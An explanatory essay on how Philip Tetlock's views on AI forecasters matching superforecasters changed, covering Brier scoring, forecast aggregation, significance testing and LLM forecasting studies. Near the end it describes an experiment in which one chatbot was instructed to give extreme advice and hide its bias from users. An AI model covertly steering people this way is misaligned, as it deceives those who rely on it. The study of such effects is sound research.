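# Philip Tetlock's changing view on whether AI forecasters will match superforecasters

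## What it means for an AI to match superforecasters

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how accurately people predict political and economic events. His main tool is the forecasting tournament, in which participants put probabilities on questions that will have a definite answer, such as whether a government will fall by June, and organizers score the forecasts once the answer is known. The tournaments identified a small group of people, called superforecasters, who consistently predict world events unusually well. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now answer the same kinds of questions. In 2019 and 2020 Tetlock doubted that machines could handle the geopolitical questions he studied. By October 2025 he was reportedly passing on a best guess that AI would match top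 human forecasters in 2026. Whether that guess proved right depends a good deal on what "match" means, which depends on how tournaments score and combine forecasts.

### From expert judgment to superforecasters

Tetlock's interest in scoring predictions goes back to a 1984 argument about the Soviet Union. As he recalled in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that the Reagan administration was pushing Moscow toward a harder line, conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change, and nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterwards both camps explained the reforms in ways that left their views intact. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities before the outcomes were known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. He published the results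 in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

The experts were overconfident. When they were 85 percent sure something would happen, it happened roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time. On some kinds of questions, they had trouble beating a rule that extended the recent trend. Tetlock does not believe that experts are useless, though some readers drew that conclusion. The study also gave its experts little reason to try hard, since he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners.

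In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence community, had five university-based teams compete to forecast questions ranging from the price of Brent crude to leadership changes in Zimbabwe. Tetlock led one team, the Good Judgment Project, with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip E. Tetlock* page. The team's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. IARPA dropped teams that missed its accuracy targets, and only Good Judgment remained after two years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021).

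Superforecasters came out of an experiment inside that tournament, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). More than 2,200 people took part in the first year. The researchers then put 60 of the best, about the top 2 percent, in five teams of twelve. If luck had produced their first-year scores, they should have fallen back toward the average in the second year. Instead, they beat every other group by a wide margin. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the tournaments, reports that superforecasters avoided the expected decline two years in a row. So the skill is real, but its size is harder to determine, because the sixty also had talented teammates and the flattering title of "superforecaster". Tetlock and colleagues left open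 how well they would have done without the title.

Tetlock has ties to two organizations that grew out of this work. Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' forecasts. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter* reports that he and Mellers founded it in 2015, but in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock credited his former project manager Terry Murray with founding it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI and human forecasts, and lists Tetlock as chief scientist on its *About FRI* page.

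Tetlock is affiliated with both FRI and Good Judgment, but only what he has said or signed counts as evidence of his view. In July 2026 FRI published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment responded with *Not So Fast*, which calls FRI's announcement of the result "clickbait". Tetlock cannot hold both positions, and his affiliations don't show which one he holds, if either.

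### The Brier score

Most of the numbers in this debate are Brier scores. A Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast (a probability from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question, which always scores exactly 0.25.

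Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also means that forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.30, because the forecaster then expects to take the maximum penalty of 1 three times in ten. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted this property when he devised the score for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

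Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues used the same scale, so their figures for yes-or-no questions have to be halved to compare them with newer ones. On the halved scale, superforecasters in the second year of the IARPA tournament averaged about 0.125 on forecasts made in the first week of a question and 0.035 in the last week. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 and 0.13. An ordinary forecaster near the deadline was therefore about as accurate as a superforecaster at the start, because more information was available by then. A fair comparison between AI and people requires both to forecast at the same time.

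A fair comparison also needs the same questions, or some correction for their difficulty. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21 on the halved scale by using only the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past, without any ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. In a desert, a forecaster with no more skill would score near zero. ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to compare forecasters who answered different questions, though the adjustment adds some uncertainty.

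### Why a group beats its members

Suppose three people forecast an event at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.14. Their mean forecast, 0.67, scores about 0.11, which is better than the average member's score. The mean forecast can never score worse than the average member, whatever the outcome, because the gap between the two scores is exactly the variance of the forecasts, here about 0.03. Averaging therefore gains nothing when everyone agrees, and it helps more the more they disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

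The person who said 0.9 beat the mean, but nobody knew beforehand who would be closest, and on the next question it may be someone else. The guarantee covers only the mean. The median of the three forecasts is 0.6, which scores 0.16, worse than the members' average score on this question. However, one extreme forecast can hardly move the median, and over many questions the median usually beats most of the individual forecasters.

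The Good Judgment Project's statisticians took a weighted average of forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. They then moved the result away from 0.5 when forecasters who usually disagreed had converged, a step known as extremizing. Tetlock gives the example of a CIA director whose advisers all estimate a probability of 0.7. If each relies on separate evidence, such as satellite pictures or a human source, the pooled evidence is stronger than any one adviser realizes, and the project's algorithm would have raised the estimate to roughly 0.85. If they have all read the same memo, the estimate should stay at 0.7. Extremizing won the tournament, though Tetlock concedes that it did "occasionally crash and burn".

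Tetlock told Conversations with Tyler that in the second year, the project's composite forecast was outperforming 99.8 percent of the forecasters whose judgments went into it. He could see the composite and could have simply copied it. Instead, he tried to correct it on some questions where he thought it was too aggressive, and he finished in the middle of the superforecasters. There is therefore a large gap in accuracy between a typical superforecaster and the best combination of forecasts, and an AI system could fall anywhere in it.

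### Four ways to match humans

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The human opponents in those two contests are quite different. "AI matches humans" can express at least four claims:

1. The AI equals the human crowd, the combined forecast of ordinary participants whom nobody selected for past accuracy.
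2. The AI equals a typical single superforecaster.
3. The AI equals the superforecaster median, the middle forecast of a group of superforecasters on each question. ForecastBench uses this as its human standard.
4. The AI equals the best team of humans working with AI.

ForecastBench results show that an AI can beat the human crowd without matching the superforecaster median. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), leading models did about as well as the median of a public survey, whose respondents had little or no forecasting experience, and significantly worse than the superforecaster median. A year later the models had overtaken the public, but the best of them, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, scoring 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

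Neither result settles the claim about a single superforecaster. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that it compared one model with the median of many people, when medians usually beat individuals. An AI that scored 0.13 would have beaten the average score of the three forecasters above (0.14) but lost to their combined forecast (0.11). A large crowd, well combined, can also outscore a good individual, so an AI may match the typical superforecaster before it matches the crowd, and these claims have no strict order of difficulty.

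Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when Metaculus compared bots with ten of its Pros, top forecasters whom it recruits as a human benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four Pros outranked every bot. The best bot therefore came fifth, ahead of the other six Pros. This is some evidence that the best AI had reached the level of a typical Pro, but it is weaker than it looks, because the top bot out of 274 was probably lucky as well as skilled.

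Matching the best team of humans using AI is a different claim from matching the superforecaster median. The median on ForecastBench comes from a single exercise in July 2024, and Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in it worked largely alone and updated little. The company sells team forecasts, so it has an interest in this objection, but the tournament data do support it on the value of teams. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that pros use LLMs too, so a "human" score from 2026 may already include some machine help. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, thinks the best forecasts will come from "human and AI" together. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, reprints Hatch's remark in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* and is inclined to accept it. An AI working alone could equal such a team only if the people in it added nothing,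 and a win over the superforecaster median cannot show that.

### Equal accuracy and "no significant difference"

Even with the human standard fixed, "matches" can mean that the two sides are equally accurate or that a test failed to find a difference. The second is much easier to achieve. Suppose a bot is worse than the superforecaster median by 0.02 Brier points on average, and the gap on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 100 questions, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the true gap. A conventional significance test needs a measured gap about twice its standard error, so only about one such tournament in six would show that the bot is worse, and the other five would find "no significant difference". With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to 0.005, and about 98 tournaments in 100 would show that the bot is worse.

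Metaculus's bot team lost to its Pro team by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025, both statistically significant differences. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots lost by 8.9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.079). That result does not show that the bots had caught up, because the 95 percent interval ran from a Pro lead of 18.8 points to a bot lead of 1, a range that includes both a near tie and a large Pro lead.

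The summer 2026 comparison is far closer. The Pro team led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Wilson writes only that the sample cannot confirm that the Pros were ahead. A high p-value does not measure how likely it is that the teams are equal. The two published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so a real lead of five points for either team would still fit the data. The result is good evidence against a gap as large as those of early 2025. To show equality, researchers would have to name in advance a difference too small to matter, say 0.01 Brier points, and collect enough questions for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. With the spread assumed above, that would take several thousand questions.

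FRI's July 2026 announcement should be read the same way. It describes several models as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecaster-level accuracy, and a footnote explains that FRI could not reject equal accuracy for any of them. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that a model truly as accurate as the superforecasters would trail them by at least the observed margin about one time in seven. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the parity finding with that qualification and adds that strong tournament results do not prove that AI agents are equal to human forecasters.

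Luck can also make AI look better than it is when many systems enter. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the human mark by luck. The bot that is truly 0.02 worse has about a 16 percent chance of posting the better score on 100 questions. With twenty such bots, if their luck were independent, the chance that at least one came out ahead would be about 97 percent. Real entrants answer overlapping questions and often share underlying models, so the true figure would be lower, but first place on a crowded leaderboard is still weaker evidence than the same score from a system that its makers had singled out beforehand.

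## What Tetlock has said about machine forecasters since 2015

Tetlock has published remarks on machine forecasters since at least 2015, when the machines that impressed people were IBM's chess and quiz computers. He was discussing statistical models by 2019 and LLMs only in 2025. His doubts about one kind of system therefore don't necessarily apply to the next.

### The 2015 book

Tetlock and Gardner end the first chapter of *Superforecasting* by asking whether computers will soon make human guesswork obsolete. The book is written in Tetlock's first person, so the answer can fairly be attributed to him. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Tetlock therefore found it "no longer impossible to imagine" a supercomputer trouncing superforecasters, after which people would watch human forecasters only for entertainment.

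Tetlock did not expect computers to match superforecasters soon. He had put the question to David Ferrucci, Watson's chief engineer. Watson could easily name two Russian leaders who had traded jobs in the past ten years, because it could look up the answer. To forecast whether two Russian leaders will trade jobs in the next ten, a computer would need to guess at Vladimir Putin's intentions, Dmitri Medvedev's character and the workings of Russian politics, and weigh them together. Tetlock and Gardner judged that this sort of forecasting was "a long way off" for computers, but did not say how many years it would take.

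Gardner recalled in 2026 that he and Tetlock had finished the book expecting the best forecasts to come from people and AI together. The chapter leans that way, using the model of freestyle chess, in which people and computers play as teams and the person occasionally overrules the computer. But it predicts this partnership only for the foreseeable future and allows for an outright machine victory. However, after describing Ferrucci's distinction between mimicking human meaning and originating it, the chapter says that human judgment will "always" occupy the second space. It is hard to tell whether Tetlock was endorsing that claim or paraphrasing Ferrucci.

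### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

In 2017 IARPA was recruiting volunteers for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament between people, machines and combinations of the two. Tetlock discussed it that November on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that the competition was IARPA's, although the episode's page, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, presents it as his current work. By 2019 he was describing himself as "not a formal competitor", so his opinions on it are those of a well-placed outsider.

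*Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* (Collins, 2018) quotes the interview at length. Tetlock thought people would struggle to beat machines at forecasting economic growth in rich countries, where decades of statistics are available. But a person who saw turbulence coming might still beat economic models, because the models often overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of past data that do not recur. He found it hard to imagine machines getting far with odd, one-off questions, such as how long the Syrian civil war would last or whether an autopsy would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's body. He thought a model for such questions would be hard to build, but said that "doesn't mean it's impossible".

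The division reflects what machine forecasters could do at the time. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, an experiment on geopolitical questions, the machine forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts the next value in a series from recent values and its own recent errors. The researchers turned these predictions into probabilities by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If such a model expects an oil price of $60 with a standard deviation of $5, it gives about a 16 percent chance of a price above $65. This works for anything with a long enough series of past values, but not for a question about Arafat's autopsy, which has no such series.

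### The doubts of 2019 and 2020

At EA Global in mid-2019, Tetlock said that algorithms "wipe the floor" with people at chess, Go and loan screening. But he said they were "not very helpful" for predicting whether the United States would be at war with Iran the next week, and that people did better. On whether that would always be so, he said "I suspect not", adding that he did not like the word "always". He thought bank loan officers and derivatives traders might have reason to fear for their jobs, but he did not think geopolitical analysts did for the moment.

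Tetlock was a little more guarded in March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler whether machine learning had made people much better at forecasting social events, such as recessions or deaths from the coronavirus. Tetlock replied that it had for certain categories of things, but that "base rates are elusive" for events like the Syrian civil war, and he saw no evidence that machine approaches worked in the domains he studied with the intelligence community. He didn't think hybrids of people and machines were overrated. He said they sounded like a great idea, but getting them to work was "trench warfare".

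Tetlock left it to IARPA to report how its competition had gone, and the published results don't show a clear winner. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes one team's hybrid system for questions such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. The system weighted human and machine forecasts partly by past accuracy, and it beat human forecasters working alone. Good Judgment advertises that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. Both can be true, because superforecasters are a much higher standard than ordinary participants. Neither result shows how well the machines did by themselves on one-off political questions, where Tetlock doubted their ability.

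The 2023 paper is also his last known statement on the subject before LLMs entered his own work. It was published in August, nine months after ChatGPT's release, but does not discuss language models. Tetlock and his co-authors called geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" and recommended human-machine hybrids. They wrote, "We doubt that humans will relinquish control to algorithms anytime soon," and did not think humans should. The quoted sentence is about who has control, so it could remain true even if machines became the better forecasters.

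### The base-rate argument

Tetlock's reasoning in 2019 and 2020 comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The questions that intelligence agencies ask have no clear base rate, because nobody can point to a large set of past cases that closely resemble the new one.
2. Algorithms need such a set, recorded as data, to learn from.
3. Therefore algorithms do poorly on these questions, for now.

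He illustrated the first premise by contrasting it with screening credit card applicants. If a bank has seen 10,000 similar applicants and a tenth of them defaulted, the standard error on that default rate is 0.3 percentage points, so the bank knows the rate very well. A forecaster who has found only ten similar civil wars, one of which ended within six months, also gets a rate of a tenth, but with a standard error of about 9.5 points, which makes it barely usable.

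Choosing which wars count as similar is another problem. Suppose one plausible set gives a rate of 5 percent and another gives 30 percent. If 30 percent is right, a forecaster who says 5 percent adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the expected Brier score on that question. By comparison, the average gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecaster median in 2025 was 0.02. In a real example from the 2023 paper, Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine have a precedent in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the circumstances of 1962 and 2023 were very different.

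Tetlock's doubts about machine forecasters had more to do with a shortage of data than with the machines themselves. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, recorded at EA Global in San Francisco in 2019, he described another of his projects, an IARPA tournament built on the strategy game Civilization V. Participants studied how one run of the game had gone and predicted what would have happened if something had been different. IARPA did not allow machine learning. Tetlock said a machine could have played the game millions of times and would have become world champion.

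In the same interview he reported a finding that weakens the first premise. Critics often told him that political events are unique, so nobody can put meaningful probabilities on them. He collected hundreds of these "allegedly unique events" and found that the best forecasters were well calibrated across them, meaning that events they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. He said such events may have "some recurrence component". Superforecasters were therefore finding usable regularities without a large data set, presumably by reading widely and drawing loose analogies.

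This makes the argument depend mostly on its second premise. LLMs weaken that premise, though this is an inference from Tetlock's argument and not something he has said. An ARIMA model cannot process news reports, but an LLM can take in the same reports, histories and commentary as a human forecaster. Asked about a civil war, it can list earlier wars, pick the ones that seem closest, estimate a rate and adjust it for the latest news. In 2023 Tetlock and his co-authors still listed knowing which reference classes to use among human strengths. In one hybrid they described for predicting the results of vaccine and drug trials, people chose their own base rates from a database of past trials and an algorithm combined the inputs. The hybrid beat the statistical model alone. LLMs weaken the first premise less, because there is still only one Syrian civil war to learn from, and an LLM can choose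 the wrong comparison as easily as a person can.

LLM forecasts may be accurate because the models borrow from human ones. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If LLMs get most of their accuracy this way, people are still supplying the judgment and the second premise is stronger than it looks. But interest rates are a poor test of that, because they have long data series and heavily traded markets, and Tetlock's argument was always about questions that have neither.

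### His respect for simple rules

Tetlock has doubts about machines, but he never had much faith in unaided human intuition either. He often cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed twenty studies and found that simple algorithms beat well-informed experts at predicting outcomes such as which parolees would return to prison. More than two hundred studies later, Tetlock and Gardner called it "indisputable" that anyone with a well-validated algorithm should use it. The average advantage is small, at 0.12 standard deviations according to a review cited in the 2023 paper. But an algorithm is also cheaper than an expert, so it is the better choice even when the two are equally accurate.

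In the 2017 interview, Tetlock estimated that second-guessing the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast had lowered his rank among the superforecasters by 33 places. In the 2020 conversation with Cowen, he said that simple extrapolation was proving hard to beat in a small COVID-19 tournament he was running, and he advised human forecasters to "be humble."

These views are consistent because Meehl's comparisons required the expert and the algorithm to have the same information. Tetlock thought algorithms could not get the relevant information about a war or a coup, since so little of it was numerical. (The Good Judgment algorithm avoided this problem by using human forecasts as its input.) Given his record of siding with algorithms, a machine that could read the news would be a good reason for him to expect a different result.

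### From "yet to beat" to "may soon"

Tetlock's first known public comments on LLM forecasts are in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. A blog that reposted the interview as *Can AI Predict the Future?* (2025) gives its date as January 14, 2025. Tetlock discussed a study he had co-written, in which the combined forecasts of several LLMs were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. He called this a "paradigm shift" and said that AI predictions "aren't just matching human expertise". Later in the interview, he qualified this by saying that the people in the comparison were "educated, reasonably numerate adults", not elite forecasters, and that superforecasters were "a challenge the LLMs have yet to beat".

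A university magazine is bound to be upbeat about its own professor's paper, so Tetlock's reservation is probably better evidence of his view than the phrase "paradigm shift". With that reservation, he claims only parity with the human crowd. He also said that AI was not about replacing people and that the best forecasts combine "human intuition" with "machine precision", much as he and Gardner had written ten years earlier.

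The 2026 date comes secondhand from Cowen. On Cowen's podcast, the election forecaster Nate Silver had said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and Cowen had said one or two. In October 2025, Cowen posted *From the Forecasting Research Institute* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He quoted FRI's announcement that its benchmark favored his answer and added, "Phil Tetlock informs me their best guess is probably sometime in 2026."

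"Their" most naturally refers to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the subject of the post. FRI staff had just published the benchmark update that Cowen was quoting, and extending the benchmark's trend line gives roughly the same date. Tetlock may have been reporting that extrapolation, a view he shared as FRI's chief scientist, or both. He evidently thought the guess was worth passing on. However, the remark is a paraphrase of someone's estimate with no probability attached, and "probably" could be Cowen's word.

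Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) quotes Tetlock from a June 2026 conference panel with Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench. Tetlock found it odd that researchers still put so much effort into making people better forecasters, given that AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". This is better evidence than Cowen's sentence because it directly quotes Tetlock giving his own opinion. It is also striking coming from him, since the purpose of the Good Judgment Project was to improve human judgment.

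Tetlock made the remark a month before FRI announced likely parity, so he was not commenting on that result, and he has made no known statement since. That August, de Neufville named Tetlock in the title of an article on AI forecasters but did not report his opinion of them. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) tells the story of Tetlock's research and then covers ForecastBench, but does not quote him on AI either.

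### Which of his views moved

Someone who said in 2020 that machines could not do something, and in 2026 that they soon might, has not necessarily changed his mind, because the machines changed in between. He has changed his mind only if he once thought a claim unlikely and later thought the same claim likely. It therefore helps to separate what Tetlock said about the machines of the time from what he said about whether and when machines would match top forecasters.

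Tetlock's view of what AI can currently do changed as the systems did. In 2019 and 2020 he doubted that statistical models could handle geopolitical questions at all. By January 2025 he accepted that combined LLMs could match an ordinary crowd of forecasters. He is not known to have said that AI already equals superforecasters, and in June 2026 he still described that as a future development. Each of these judgments could have been correct when he made it.

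Tetlock's view on whether machines could ever match top human forecasters has changed less than his reputation as a skeptic suggests. He could imagine it in 2015, declined to call it impossible in 2017, and suspected in 2019 that the human advantage would not last. He never ruled it out, though he now emphasizes the possibility much more.

Tetlock's view has changed most clearly on timing, from "a long way off" in 2015 to "sometime in 2026", if that guess was his, and then to "soon". But the size of the change is uncertain. Eleven years might count as a long way off, and nobody seems to have asked him in 2020 for the probability that a machine would match superforecasters by 2026. If he would have said 5 percent, he has changed his mind a great deal, but much less if he would have said 30. At the Harvard panel, Tetlock complained about experts who use phrases like "a distinct possibility",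 which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent and can't be scored, but his own public remarks about AI are also too vague to score.

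## Tetlock's experiments with language models

Tetlock co-wrote three experimental papers on LLM forecasting with Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics, published in 2024 and 2025. One compares a group of models with a human crowd, one studies people forecasting with an AI assistant, and one tests whether changing models' instructions makes them more accurate. None of them compares AI with superforecasters, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2026 guess.

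### Twelve models against a human crowd

In 2023, Schoenegger and Peter Park of MIT found that GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50 percent to every question. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a group of models would do better. It used twelve models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models, and 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024 and whether the Conservatives would hold a seat in a British by-election.

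The researchers asked each model every question three times within 48 hours of the question opening, and included background and the rules for settling it. They instructed the model to act as a superforecaster, consider base rates and give reasons before its forecast. They used the median of all the answers, up to 36 per question, as the LLM crowd's forecast and compared it with the median of the human participants at about the same time. The tournament included 925 people who made at least one forecast.

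The LLM crowd had an average Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. The LLM crowd did significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent (p = 0.026). The two crowds' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.85), but that is weak evidence that they were equally accurate. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference, so the LLM crowd could have been about 0.09 worse than the human crowd or 0.07 better. Some of this uncertainty comes from the test, which treated the two sets of scores as independent samples even though both crowds answered the same questions.

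Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test they had not planned in advance. It ruled out a difference of more than 0.081 in either direction. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, attacked this margin in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, its September 2024 critique of four papers. Someone who always answers 50 percent would trail the human crowd by 0.06, which is within the margin. The margin is also wider than the gap between superforecasters' combined forecasts (0.146) and those of all participants on Good Judgment's public platform (0.195).

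FutureSearch is right about the margin, although the 50-percent forecaster would not have passed the test, which requires nearly the whole range of uncertainty to fit inside that margin. The comparison with superforecasters is a more serious problem for the study. Ordinary crowds trail superforecasters by about 0.05, and if the LLM crowd had truly trailed the human crowd by that much, a study of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four.

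Schoenegger and colleagues concede much of this. In the published version, which came out two months after the critique, they call the bounds wide and write that they are "unable to identify a narrow null effect". In their preprint, they also thank Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, two of the critique's authors, for helping to find a coding error in the equivalence test. FutureSearch disclosed that it would lose much of its work if simple LLM systems could forecast at a superhuman level. By 2026 it was claiming that its own AI forecaster beat the stock market, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

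FutureSearch also objected that nine of the twelve models could not search the internet, so the ensemble would usually miss recent news. But search made no visible difference in this study. GPT-4 scored 0.15 without it and 0.16 with it, and Cohere's Coral, which had internet access, scored worst at 0.38. The background supplied with each question may have been enough for the models to forecast without search, or the human crowd may have been easy to match. The crowd's forecasts came from the first days of each question, and its members were not elite forecasters, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton.

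A larger study by Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley gives a better idea of how well LLMs could forecast. Their system searched the news and scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). FutureSearch thought this was by far the best of the four papers and considered 0.03 a large gap. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) argues that the two studies don't really conflict, because a tie on 31 questions is compatible with a small loss. Given both studies, the LLM systems of the time were most likely slightly less accurate than an ordinary crowd.

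One important strength of the small study is that nobody knew the answers when the twelve models made their forecasts. Many tests of AI forecasters use questions that have already been settled, so the answers can leak in through training data or search results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons to be careful about claims of human-level forecasting. One is this leakage, and the other is that test results may not carry over to real forecasting. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* includes the twelve-model study among those that FutureSearch faulted for leakage, but FutureSearch made no such complaint about it.

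The models also leaned toward "yes". Their average forecast was 57 percent, but only 14 of the 31 events, or 45 percent, happened. The paper compares this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Lowering every forecast by 12 points would have improved the models' average score by about 0.015. Taking the median of the models' forecasts doesn't remove an error that most of them share. But with so few questions, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 9 points, so some of the apparent bias may be due to chance.

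These results also give little evidence that a crowd of models beats a good single model. The ensemble scored better than nine of its twelve members, but GPT-4, at 0.15, did better than both the ensemble and the human crowd, though neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 had failed to beat a constant forecast of 50 percent in the earlier tournament, which suggests that results can vary a lot between small sets of questions.

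### What the human forecasts added

In the paper's second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast the same 31 questions, then saw the human median and could revise their forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The paper reports these as gains of 17 to 28 percent. Both models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median, as a sensible forecaster would.

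Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did even better than the forecasts the models revised after seeing that median, scoring 0.13 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude 2. Both differences were statistically significant, though the comparison was exploratory.

The human median improved the models' forecasts by either method, which supports the claim that humans still add something. But the humans may mainly have contributed news. Neither model could search the internet, and people knew more because the researchers collected the human medians later than in the first study. A model that could read the same news might have gained less from seeing the human forecast.

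The result also doesn't show that averaging in the models' forecasts made the human median more accurate. In their preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues compare the average with the revised machine forecasts, not with the human median alone. That comparison can be partly reconstructed, because the Brier score of an average of two forecasts equals the mean of their scores minus a quarter of their mean squared difference. Given GPT-4's scores, the average beat the human median only if the two forecasts typically differed by more than about 28 percentage points. For Claude 2, the figure is about 40 points. Because those gaps are large, the human median may well have been the most accurate forecast of all.

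*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) provides better evidence that a weaker forecaster can help a stronger one. LLMs predicted neuroscience results better than human experts did, but adding a human to a team of models always improved the team when the method gave more weight to confident answers. Without that weighting, adding a human did not reliably help. The models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled the humans', so a human was more likely than another model to catch an error the models shared. If the same holds for world events, superforecasters could remain useful even after an AI becomes more accurate than they are.

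### People with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Tetlock and Ezra Karger, tested whether an LLM assistant makes people better forecasters. The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and kept 991 after excluding those who, for example, failed an attention check or never used the assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the ruble's exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power.

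The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots:

- A GPT-4-Turbo assistant with instructions based on Tetlock's advice for superforecasters, such as starting from base rates and breaking problems into parts.
- The same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and hide its bias.
- An older and weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all, which served as the control.

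The forecasts were quantities, so the researchers used absolute errors instead of Brier scores. They limited extreme answers and rescaled the errors to average them across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24 percent lower) and 0.64 with the bad one (28 percent lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is surprising because the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the good one overestimated the number of migrants by 20 percent and the bad one by 471 percent.

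The Bitcoin question explains much of the anomaly. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and answered far too low. The bad assistant pushed people toward enormous numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent, and the difference between them became significant. The authors find this analysis plausible but stress that they had not planned to exclude the question and that others need to replicate the result.

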